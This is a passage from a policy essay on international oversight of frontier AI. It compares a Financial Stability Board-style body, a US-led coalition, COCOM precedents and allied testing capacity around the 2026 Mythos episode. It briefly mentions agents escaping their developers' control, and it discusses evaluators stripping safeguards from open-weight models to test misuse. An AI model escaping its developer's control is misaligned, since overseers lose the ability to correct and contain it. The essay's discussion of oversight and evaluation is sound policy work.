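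The routine shares a weakness with the Hiroshima reporting framework, because governments supply most of the information about themselves. But the peers know the subject and have often faced the same problems at home, so a vague answer is harder to get away with than on a public form that nobody assesses. The FSB also publishes its findings, but it has no penalty like that of the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, which puts countries with serious failings on public lists.

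The whole exercise took seven and a half months. At the pace the UK AI Security Institute has measured, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models reliably complete would nearly triple in that time. Such a review is too slow to help decide whether to release a model. It could still show allies which governments have a working incident channel, a testing team with security clearance or a legal route to a developer's records, because these change much more slowly than the models.

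The two most recent country reviews on the Financial Stability Board's *Peer Review Reports* page, of Spain and the Netherlands, both examine cyber resilience in the financial sector, a subject close to AI testing. An AI board could borrow much of their method rather than invent a standard from scratch.

### Where members followed through

In 2025 the G20 asked how many of the reforms agreed over 15 years the members had carried out. Quarles led the review with a small group of senior officials. Their interim report lists some successes that the board's supporters can cite, but also much unfinished work.

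| Reform | What members have done | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives traded outside exchanges | Largely complete, with many more trades going through central clearing houses | Better use of the data that firms report |
| Failure of very large banks | Rules on loss-absorbing capital, and groups that plan for a crisis across borders | Funding, legal powers and practical steps to make creditors bear losses |
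| Basel III capital and liquidity rules | Partly in place | Full adoption, on a timeline now nearing two decades |
| Pay that rewards excessive risk | Banks relatively advanced | Insurers and asset managers lag behind |
| Investment funds and other non-banks | Significant progress | Protection against sudden withdrawals, and data on securities lending |

Progress on payments between countries has also been disappointing. The G20 launched a plan in 2020 to make them cheaper, faster and more transparent. The plan's main indicators improved only slightly between 2023 and 2025, and the FSB thought the world was unlikely to meet the targets by 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB Publishes Consolidated Progress Report for G20 Roadmap on Cross-Border Payments*. In November 2026 the FSB again called for more work by national authorities and private companies, as the title of its *Further work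 by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026) indicates.

Quarles saw a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years". The members had agreed to all these reforms by consensus, so disagreement over the text cannot fully explain the trend. In his interim report, he deliberately left the reasons for later. The final review, which Bailey sent to the G20 in October 2026, examines whether the way the FSB designs its policies helps members to carry them out.

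Members may do best where a supervisor already has firm control over a few large institutions. This would explain why progress has been faster on the biggest banks than among insurers and funds. Basel III does not fit this explanation, because it applies to banks that supervisors know very well. Perhaps domestic politics matters more than legal power once a reform begins to cost an important industry money. Either explanation suggests that reforms would be hard to carry out in AI, where developers have little history of supervision and governments badly want the investment.

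The derivatives reform is more encouraging. The countries that have not finished it account for only a small share of world trading, which suggests that a reform can be mostly effective if the places with most of the business adopt it. For frontier AI, that means above all the United States, so a board would need fewer governments to act than the FSB did, but the United States would have to be among them.

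### What the FSB has done about frontier AI

The FSB has already had to deal with a frontier AI model, so there is some evidence of how the similar board Canada proposes would cope. In April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos raised fears of autonomous cyberattacks, FSB representatives discussed the model during the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, chairs the FSB committee that monitors risks. Claims Journal reported that he promised the FSB would share what was available "so that everybody is working with the right information". The FSB was collecting information from its members to pass on through its network of central banks and regulators. Macklem said there was no immediate attack or crisis, but that officials had "work to do" in judging how serious the risk was.

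Supporters of a technology stability board have this kind of exchange in mind. The officials already knew each other and had a committee for the purpose, so they could start without negotiating a new agreement. They also worried that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to Mythos. The FSB could circulate what its members knew about the model, but it had no way to let a central bank in Europe or Asia try it.

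Bailey also asked Anthropic in May to brief the FSB on what Mythos had found, according to The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*. A briefing can be useful, but the developer chooses what to present, so the FSB is in much the same position as a reader of company reports.

The FSB made its strongest statement in a letter from Bailey to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, published on 31 August. He called cyber risk the most immediate concern that frontier AI raised for the financial system, and asked countries to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment as a priority", in the wording of the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). His two previous letters had concentrated on topics including the Middle East conflict and private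 credit, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*.

Financial watchdogs rarely take an interest in how technology companies release their products. Bailey's reason for doing so was that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). He also warned that many countries have no system for managing how advanced models enter their financial sectors, and told banks and their technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, connects the letter with the summer's agent incidents.

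Bailey did not say who should check a model before release, or what "appropriate steps" would be. The FSB would look at what it could do itself "within its mandate and expertise", and its mandate is financial stability. A model that helps someone make a pathogen would fall outside that mandate, as would most cases of an agent escaping its developer's control. Canada's case for a separate board is strongest for these risks, because the FSB can address AI risks only where they reach the financial system.

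The FSB has meanwhile finished a set of sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. It published a draft on 10 June (publication list beside Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*) and the final version four months later, on 15 October, which is quick for an international body. The practices help a bank use a model responsibly, but they do not cover whether the model was fit for release.

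### Rehearsals in the G7 finance track

The G7's finance ministries and central banks practise for crises. On 18 May 2026 the G7 Cyber Expert Group completed a simulation of a large cyberattack on several G7 countries, according to EconoTimes. In October, Japan's finance minister announced tabletop exercises on AI, in which officials meet to talk through what they would do as an imagined crisis unfolds. These exercises would presumably build on the May simulation.

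The exercises would suit the risks that worry Bailey. AI can shorten the time between finding a software flaw and exploiting it, and many banks depend on the same suppliers, so officials may have only hours to decide whom to call and what to shut down. In an exercise, they can discover in an afternoon that two ministries each expected the other to contact the developer. A board would benefit from these exercises, but the G7 can hold them without one. The exercises test the governments' response rather than the model, so officials would still have to rely on someone else's claims about what an attacker could do with the model.

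### Where banks and AI developers differ

One objection to the analogy is that most AI institutes lack the legal power over developers that financial authorities had over banks. When central banks and supervisors began to coordinate, they could already demand records from banks at home, send in inspectors and, in the end, take away a licence. They could therefore act immediately on an agreement reached in Basel. A board of AI institutes would be coordinating requests for cooperation.

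The FSB's members also lacked some of the powers they needed. Before 2008, many countries had no proper legal procedure for winding up a giant bank. Governments agreed on a common standard and then passed laws to meet it, so the standard helped to create the missing powers. An AI board could do the same by setting out what access a government ought to have and then reviewing which members had it. This argument seems right, but the process is slow. More than 15 years after the crisis, Quarles still found that some members lacked the legal powers to deal with obstacles to winding up a bank.

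Canada could also avoid part of the problem by giving the seats to ministries and regulators instead of the institutes. A minister can propose a law, and the European Commission already has powers over providers of general-purpose models. The institutes would advise the board on testing, much as technical committees support finance ministers.

The concentration of frontier developers in the United States is harder to fix. Large banks are based in many countries and operate in many more, so a supervisor in London or Tokyo who asks about a foreign bank's local branch knows that the bank's home supervisor will one day want the same help. On an AI board, most members would want information from Washington and would have little of the same kind to offer in return.

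Supporters can reply that financial regulators have long worked with unequal partners. Not every FSB member is home to a global bank, so the terms of the backstop review covered other important banks in the countries without one. An AI board could likewise review the United States on its oversight of developers and Italy on how safely its hospitals and power companies use the models. Allies also have things that Washington might want, such as testing staff, reports of incidents on their own networks and large markets for American products.

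Finance also offers a more specific model. For each of the largest banks, the home country's supervisor runs a crisis management group with supervisors from the other main countries where the bank operates. They share information about the bank and plan for its failure. Governments could form a similar group for each leading developer, chaired by the home government and including a few trusted allies. Its discussions would be much easier to keep confidential than those of a 24-member board. The group would still depend on the home government inviting the others, however much expertise the allies pooled.

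The Mythos episode is the closest thing to a trial of this idea, and the result was mixed. A standing body with experienced people and an established network began to share information within weeks, which a new group of officials could hardly have done. Yet members outside the United States still could not examine the model themselves. A technology stability board with the FSB's powers would probably be good at spreading warnings and at embarrassing governments that had not prepared. To evaluate models before release, as Solomon wants, it would also need access to them. The FSB has never had to ask for access to banks, because its members' own inspectors could already examine them.

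## The case for a coalition led by the United States

A technology stability board would have to ask the US government or the developers for access to models. Supporters of a coalition led by the United States want to start with the government that can grant that access. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued for such a coalition to the G7's leaders at a closed working lunch during the Evian summit on 17 June 2026.

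Leading AI executives proposed that the United States should lead because the most advanced models come from there, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). The argument is about which government's rules a developer has to obey. If Italy bans an untested model, the developer can give up its Italian customers and release the model everywhere else, but the American government has power over the company itself, including its staff, its servers and its right to export. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, belongs to an American company. A single American order had already led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

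That order proved that Washington can stop a model, but making developers test models properly takes a different kind of rule, and the United States had done much less about that. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit models voluntarily for safety testing 30 days before general release. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 9 October President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American rules could bind the leading developers better than any other country's, but many of those rules do not exist yet.

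### What the executives asked for

An unnamed source told CNBC that Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on structured access to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components, and to exclude China. The source said he also named cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence as areas for joint work. Quartz (2026) describes the chip proposal as coordinated limits on exports to China, which fits with freer trade among the members. Amodei told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to Axios' *New global order* (2026).

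Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) quotes Hassabis asking for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. His proposal is closer to what an AI institute would need than Amodei's list, which is mostly about who gets models and chips. PYMNTS likens the result of Amodei's list to a NATO for AI. Neither man is reported to have said who would run the tests or whether allies would see the results.

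Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, separately proposed an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide expert, impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told the leaders, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). In the remarks OpenAI released, he did not put any country in charge of the forum.

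That changed the same day, when Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the United States would lead the process and that agreed standards could help ensure continued access to frontier models (Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026)). Two weeks later, Altman called for a "US-led international forum" in the Financial Times. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), it would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", so a forum for testing would also be a way to decide who gets the models.

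Altman argued that the forum could govern the labs and protect them from commercial pressure to race. He compared it to aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). SiliconANGLE objects that inspectors can walk around an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but outsiders see very little of how a developer trains a model. That limited visibility helps the case for American leadership, since Washington is best placed to demand a developer's records. But the IAEA's inspectors work for an agency with a board of many governments. If the forum's testers worked for the American government, their analysis would be hard to call impartial.

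### How governments responded

Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said that AI needed care and that America was ahead of China. In the remarks Axios reports, he did not commit to a coalition or a standards body, although his secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury had attended.

Carney agreed that the United States could play a lead role, according to CNBC's sources, but would not comment publicly. An OpenAI official said Carney had likened Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). The board Canada proposed in September may therefore have started as Carney's version of the American-led plan. If so, the comparison changed the plan a good deal, because the Financial Stability Board works by consensus and has no permanent national leader.

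The French president wanted a joint platform where democracies would set common standards and share what they learn about AI's effects on security (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). He said the leaders had agreed to work on this and that ministers would finalise it in September, but he did not say that the United States should run it. Newsday (2026) quotes him as wanting the relevant government agencies to cooperate first. When the digital ministers took up frontier AI in October, they produced a chair's statement with a list of options, not a finished platform.

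Other Europeans talked mainly about access. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for "intensive co-ordination" with Washington and said the new technologies should be available to all countries, according to The National. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that sharing the best models was in both sides' interest. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that she also praised American efforts to make companies introduce powerful models responsibly. Britain, Italy and Japan do not seem to have taken a public position on who should lead.

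Lehane said there was "a coalescing" among the countries and companies in the room. That is probably a fair description of their views on the general idea of a forum of democracies. But the only reported support from another government for American leadership of the forum came from Carney, in private.

### The trusted partners scheme

Allied governments had just lost access to Anthropic's best models, which was a more urgent problem for them than standards. Representatives of several countries raised it with the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at the summit's opening dinner on 15 June. They discussed letting "trusted partners" use restricted American models. Diplomats quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* said the partners could be countries or companies.

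The partners would have received the models for cyber defence. Anthropic's Mythos is very good at finding flaws in computer code, so a power company can use it to find its own weaknesses before an attacker does. Before the American order, Anthropic had given selected organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos, including ones that run hospitals, water systems and communications, and some foreign organisations were already using it this way. The scheme would have restored part of the access they had lost, but the American government, rather than Anthropic, would have chosen the users.

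Nobody published what the partners would have to do in return. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* expected them to accept conditions on use and oversight that satisfied Washington. Those would presumably include security rules to keep a model away from third countries. Lehane's and Altman's remarks suggest that partners might also have to adopt common standards. That could be difficult for the EU, because a Commission spokesman said in July that the EU's laws were "not up for negotiation" (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026)).

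The talks also left open whether there would be one agreement or many. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* described the talks as exploratory and said that nobody had agreed to anything. Under one agreement, the allies would all have the same terms and could object together if Washington broke them. With separate agreements, Washington could offer Japan more than France, or threaten to withdraw one country's access without upsetting the others.

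On 16 June, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that the administration would refuse them access, but a day later *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reported that Macron expected progress in the coming weeks.

Access widened through American licences rather than a G7 agreement. Later in June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that these partners were specific organisations on a list, and that the change gave access to major American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees. On 30 June the administration lifted the export controls on both models, but the Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose them.

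The EU meanwhile had to negotiate with both Anthropic and the US government. At the start of July the Commission was still hoping to get Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected users, and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The EU's bilateral technology dialogue with the United States was at a fairly early stage, and an EU delegation was there to work out how often it should meet and at what level.

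Two people told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies and other organisations could use the newest models (reported in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the White House approved releases. The phrase from Evian then became the name of an American programme that gives companies early access to advanced models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls it one of the most sought-after memberships in corporate America, although the terms were unclear to outsiders.

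As of December 2026, the G7 has not announced a trusted partners agreement between governments. But the United States can assemble a coalition when it wants to. In June an American official announced that 35 countries had signed a declaration on AI under Pax Silica, the US-led effort to secure AI supply chains, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica the same month, but this did not guarantee them the right to use or test American frontier models.

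### Using a model is different from evaluating it

Much of the discussion at Evian treated two kinds of access as one. A bank that uses Mythos to check its software needs a working account and a model that follows instructions. The bank can leave the developer's safeguards on and does not need to know much about how the developer built the model.

Evaluators want to find out what a malicious user could do with a model, preferably before its release. If the model refuses to discuss dangerous viruses, they have to determine whether it lacks the information or its safeguards are blocking the answer. That may require a version with weaker safeguards, a much higher query limit than ordinary customers get, and technical help from the developer. Evaluators also need permission to share the results.

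A government with ordinary access can run some useful tests on a released model. The EU wanted access to Mythos partly to study its implications. But such tests come after release, and the model's safeguards may keep testers from learning what matters most. As diplomats described it, the trusted partners scheme was about using models, so even if the G7 had agreed to it in full, an allied institute might still have had to wait for release to test one.

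Events in Britain showed that a country can have access to a company's public models without being able to test its latest one. In September, when Anthropic's public models were back on sale, the company declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that some in Britain feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. A month later, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers not to give the British institute new models before release, but had since dropped the request. The White House and the companies did not immediately comment, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

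If the Telegraph is right, the United States stopped Britain's pre-release testing with a request, then allowed it again by changing its mind. The change is good for Britain but less reassuring as a basis for a coalition, since the American framework for frontier models was still unpublished. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that it was unclear whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

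### COCOM, an earlier American-led club

The United States has led a technology coalition before. From 1950 to 1994 it and its allies coordinated their exports to the Soviet bloc and China through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM. The committee met in Paris and had a small staff. By the end its 17 members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

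COCOM is the closest precedent for Amodei's proposal, because its members agreed on which technologies were dangerous and who could have them, and the United States was its strongest member and the source of much of the technology. However, COCOM did not test products for safety, and it existed to keep technology from adversaries rather than to share it with allies.

The members kept one list of weapons, one of nuclear materials and equipment, and one of industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and precision machine tools. They spent much of their time arguing over the industrial list, including how powerful a computer had to be before they restricted it. An AI club would have similar arguments about which models to cover, and would need to revise its decisions much more often.

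Every member had to agree before COCOM added an item to a list. If a company wanted to sell a listed item to a Soviet buyer, its government usually had to ask the other members for an exception, and any of them could refuse. This applied to American companies too, so the United States gave its allies a say over some of its own exports. Nothing reported about the trusted partners scheme would give allies such a say.

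COCOM had no treaty. Governments made informal commitments, kept the discussions confidential, and carried out the decisions under their own export laws. The committee had no inspectors and could not fine anyone. The United States did not always get its way. In 1957 Britain dropped the stricter controls that members had applied to China, despite American objections, and most of the others followed. But COCOM lasted more than four decades, which suggests that allies can cooperate for a long time without a treaty if they broadly agree on the threat.

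### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

In the early 1980s, West European companies had contracts to help build a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The American government thought the pipeline would earn the Soviet Union hard currency and make Europe dependent on its gas. COCOM's members had not agreed to restrict equipment for the pipeline, but after Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying that equipment.

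On 18 June 1982 President Reagan extended the ban on supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to foreign companies that made American-designed equipment under licence. The turbines for the Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe needed rotors designed by General Electric, which the French company Alsthom-Atlantique was licensed to make. The extended ban prohibited Alsthom-Atlantique from delivering parts made in France under a contract it had already signed.

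The allies refused to comply. France ordered companies to honour their contracts, and Britain used a law against foreign interference in its trade to forbid several companies to obey the American ban. To punish some of the companies that delivered, Washington restricted their access to American goods and technology. In November Reagan lifted the sanctions and announced that the allies would work towards a common policy on trade with the East. France promptly denied that it had agreed to this, and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline.

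The dispute shows that a leading country that controls a technology may act alone when its allies refuse to go along. The allies could resist because the factories were in Europe and the engineers already knew how to make the parts. A European hospital that uses an American model over the internet is in a much weaker position, because if the developer switches the model off, there is no local factory that a French court could order to keep making it.

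### The Toshiba and Kongsberg sale

In the same years, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers very precisely. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. COCOM's rules prohibited the sale, so the exporters told their governments the equipment was a simpler type that the rules allowed.

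COCOM learned of the deception from a former employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal, who wrote to the committee at the end of 1985. COCOM asked Japan about it, and the Japanese trade ministry accepted Toshiba Machine's denial. The police in Japan and Norway investigated in 1987, only after the United States had pressed both countries with more evidence. American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy make its submarines quieter. Others doubt how much difference the machines made, because the Soviet Union had started to quieten its submarines before it received them.

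Congress then barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from selling in the United States for three years. Japan increased its penalties for illegal exports and hired more staff to check licences. Until then, the club's own rules had achieved little. Each government was supposed to check its own exporters, and Japan had little to gain from finding a violation by an important one.

This case offers some support for an American-led AI coalition. The United States had intelligence agencies that could follow up a tip, and a market that no large company wanted to lose. It could use both against a company in an allied country that transferred a restricted model. They would be much less useful if an American developer hid a bad test result. An ally that suspected this would probably have to ask Washington to investigate a company Washington was relying on to stay ahead of China. Japan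 was in a similar position in 1985, and it accepted the company's word.

### Objections and replies

Many allies worry about depending on the United States. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) points out that to get access to a model, the EU had to negotiate with the government that could switch it off rather than the company that made it. Al Majalla adds that access could divide the West into allies trusted to use the best models and allies treated as ordinary customers.

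One reply is that the allies already depend on American models, and a coalition would at least give them rules instead of favours. Omran Sharaf, a minister from the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should be included in the process so that they would apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". Washington also has a reason to be reliable. Saif Khan, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, expects erratic controls to push other countries towards Chinese models that anyone can download. These are good arguments for rules, but rules would help the allies only if they also applied to Washington. None of the plans floated at Evian is known to have required Washington even to give notice before withdrawing access.

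The companies' commercial interest is easier to deal with. Brookings calls their offer "obviously self-serving", because one set of standards would save them from following different laws in different countries. Large developers can also afford tests and audits that might ruin a small competitor, and limits on chip exports would hold back their Chinese rivals. The executives may still be right about the risks, which they see before anyone else does.

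Brookings would accept the offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. It cites the Financial Action Task Force, whose blacklist can cut a country off from much of the financial system. Both conditions are sensible, but Brookings also wants the standards to cover competition and smaller companies' access to computing power. Washington would probably fight hard over these issues, and a coalition that had to settle them first might not test a model for years.

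The most serious problem is that the leader faces no check. Chatham House describes American policy as volatile and sees a shift towards "ad hoc government control". In early August the administration reportedly finalised its framework for frontier developers without publishing it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary in name only. Allied governments cannot tell what the rules are, and neither can the organisations on the American left and right that have asked for the framework's release.

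The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* suggests starting with a dialogue between the United States and the EU and building a wider coalition from there. The two have already committed, as part of their trade framework, to pursuing mutual recognition in cybersecurity. The EU also has a large market and its own law on AI models, so it could bargain with the United States on more equal terms than most allies could alone.

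COCOM's consensus rule let allies block some American exports, so a formal check on the leader is conceivable. Allies could ask for a modern version that required the members' consent, or at least some warning, before Washington cut off access it had promised. But the United States accepted COCOM's rule because its allies made computers and machine tools that it wanted to keep from Moscow, and it needed their cooperation. Today the best equivalents are probably the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips and the Japanese materials that go into them. Pax Silica is meant to secure those supply chains, and the Europeans who joined it in June did so while the White House was still restricting their access to frontier models.

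## The case for testing capacity that does not depend on Washington

A US-led coalition can give allies access to frontier models, but the United States can also withdraw it. Critics of this dependence want Canada, Japan, Britain and the European countries to be able to test models themselves and act on the results whatever the White House decides. Few governments say this so bluntly. Most treat their own testing capacity as insurance and hope to keep working with Washington.

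Newsday reports that Macron, speaking at Evian, was glad American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called the order of 12 June a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He urged the United States not to keep its best models to itself, and promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation broke down.

Britain had started earlier, in April, when Liz Kendall, speaking as technology secretary, said the country would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Middle powers are countries that have some international influence but cannot match the United States or China. Kendall's reason was that the UK AI Security Institute had just shown that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments wanted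 to learn from the institute's work. She added that this should not weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States.

By September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory tests of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Carney also signed the call, so Canada is pursuing both its board and a wider campaign.

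### The argument from technological sovereignty

Hospitals, banks and ministries in allied countries increasingly rely on models that another government can switch off. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told the Associated Press that this could put Europe or Canada in "an extremely vulnerable position". The Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, which let a country influence, develop and deploy the technology in line with its own interests.

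Few countries can afford such a strategy in full. According to Reuters, five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese capabilities, but argues that middle powers can keep "meaningful technological agency" by working together.

Testing is probably the cheapest part of sovereignty to acquire. A government can find out what a frontier model can do without building one, and its own results would be useful in a dispute like the one in June. Washington cited national security as its reason for the order, while Anthropic said the concern did not justify taking the models offline. An ally without its own test results had no good way to tell who was right.

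So far, though, governments have put most of their money into things other than testing. Bitter sees a consensus in the G7 that dependence on the United States is a liability, and points to hundreds of billions of dollars for programmes such as the EU's InvestAI and France's PROQCIMA. InvestAI is mainly for building AI, and PROQCIMA is for quantum computers. Both show that governments want independence, but neither gives an institute in Paris or Ottawa a model to test.

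### What Britain and Canada have promised each other

The partnership that Britain and Canada renewed on 13 October is closer to what an allied mechanism needs. It began with an agreement in May 2024. Under the new version, the Cabinet Office says, the two governments will develop compatible standards so that each can recognise good security practice in the other's country. They will also share more information, including lessons on making their societies more resilient, and set up regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods.

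The commitments on testing itself are weaker. The two governments are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and announced no budget or timetable for either. If they go ahead, one institute could test a model's hacking skills while the other looked at biology. This would save time for both institutes and the developer, though each institute would still need access to the model.

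The two governments will send sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels". The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Using its channels makes sense because they are secure and the officials who use them already have clearance. But the partnership includes the United States and leaves out France, Germany and Japan. If an American agency supplied a finding, originator control would let that agency decide whether Britain could pass the finding to Canada. A wider group of middle powers would need another way to exchange secrets.

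### The Paris Call

Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, in Paris and by video, to discuss AI safety. The meeting led to a joint declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first signatories listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) were six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral) and four civil society groups.

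A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list, bringing the total to nine countries, four of them in the G7. It left out the Japanese developer Sakana AI, perhaps by mistake. The German developer Black Forest Labs and the Italian developer Domyn signed, but their governments are on neither list. The United States is also missing from both, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

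The signatories made three sets of commitments. The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, which would build on existing frameworks. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for material such as test protocols and results. This sharing may be the most useful promise for a group without the United States, because small institutes could learn from tests they cannot afford to run. The most dangerous findings would presumably count as sensitive and not be published.

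The second set concerns responsibility. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The text does not specify who decides what is appropriate. A company that currently chooses which institutes may see an unreleased model could continue to do so without breaking its promise.

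Developers made a firmer commitment to have ways of shutting their models down, including during training and internal use. They and the governments also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise. That promise could have real force in countries with binding standards, but companies have little to comply with elsewhere.

The third set is about warnings. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential and commit to sharing information, but on the details they only "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents and sharing timely information about serious ones. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". If the Call had been in force in July, it would not have specified whom OpenAI should notify about the Hugging Face breach, or how soon.

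The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, has no secretariat, and imposes no penalty on signatories that ignore it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, said the Call lacks teeth. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how well they can work without the United States and China.

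Macron had described the result more generously on the day of the meeting, writing that everyone had made commitments on independent and public evaluation, alerts after serious incidents and developers' responsibility. The declaration covers these subjects, but its wording is much more tentative than his. A better defence of the declaration is that it remains open to new signatories, and three governments joined almost at once. It also publicly commits OpenAI and Anthropic to the principle that outsiders should test their models. If either company refuses an institute's request, the institute can at least ask why testing was not appropriate.

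### Money, staff and computers

The funding and staffing that governments announced when they set up their institutes give a rough idea of who could do the work, though the figures are now two or three years old. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years in 2024. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in fiscal year 2024. The European Commission planned for about 140 people in its AI Office, but they also have to enforce the AI Act, so only some of them can test models.

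If these figures are any guide, a group without the United States would not be short of testing money by comparison. It would lack the access that Washington can secure and the secret knowledge of American agencies. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, points out that government institutes can use national security information that developers do not have. Britain and France could supply some of this knowledge themselves, because they have nuclear weapons and long experience of biological and chemical defence.

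Staff may be harder to find than money. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with bringing excellent technical people into government for less than companies pay. They call these staff its most critical asset and warn against giving them too many jobs. The problem must be worse in Canada, where about C$10 million a year would probably pay for a few dozen specialists at most, before any other costs.

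Computing power is less of an obstacle than the 70% figure suggests. Testing a model takes far less of it than training does, and closed models usually run on the developer's machines even when an outsider tests them. An institute mainly needs large computers of its own for models it can download. The British government promised its institute priority access to the national AI supercomputers, and other members might be able to share them.

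The institutes can already share software. The British institute publishes Inspect, a free set of tools for building and running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it is used by several other national institutes and by independent evaluators, including some in the United States. A small institute can therefore start with tests that others have built. Because anyone can keep a copy of open-source software, a political quarrel would not stop the work.

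### What a group without the United States could test

The group would have the most freedom with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Testers need no permission from the developer or any government to keep a copy, repeat a test a year later or change the model. They can even remove its safeguards to see what it would do for a criminal who had done the same. Signatories of the Paris Call acknowledge this removal as a risk, but it is useful to evaluators. If allied hospitals and companies turn to Chinese open-weight models because access to American models is unreliable, such tests will become more important.

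Models on public sale are the next easiest to test. An institute can open an account on the day of release and start testing. But the safeguards would still be on, and the developer can limit or close the account. The June order shows that the model can also become unavailable overnight.

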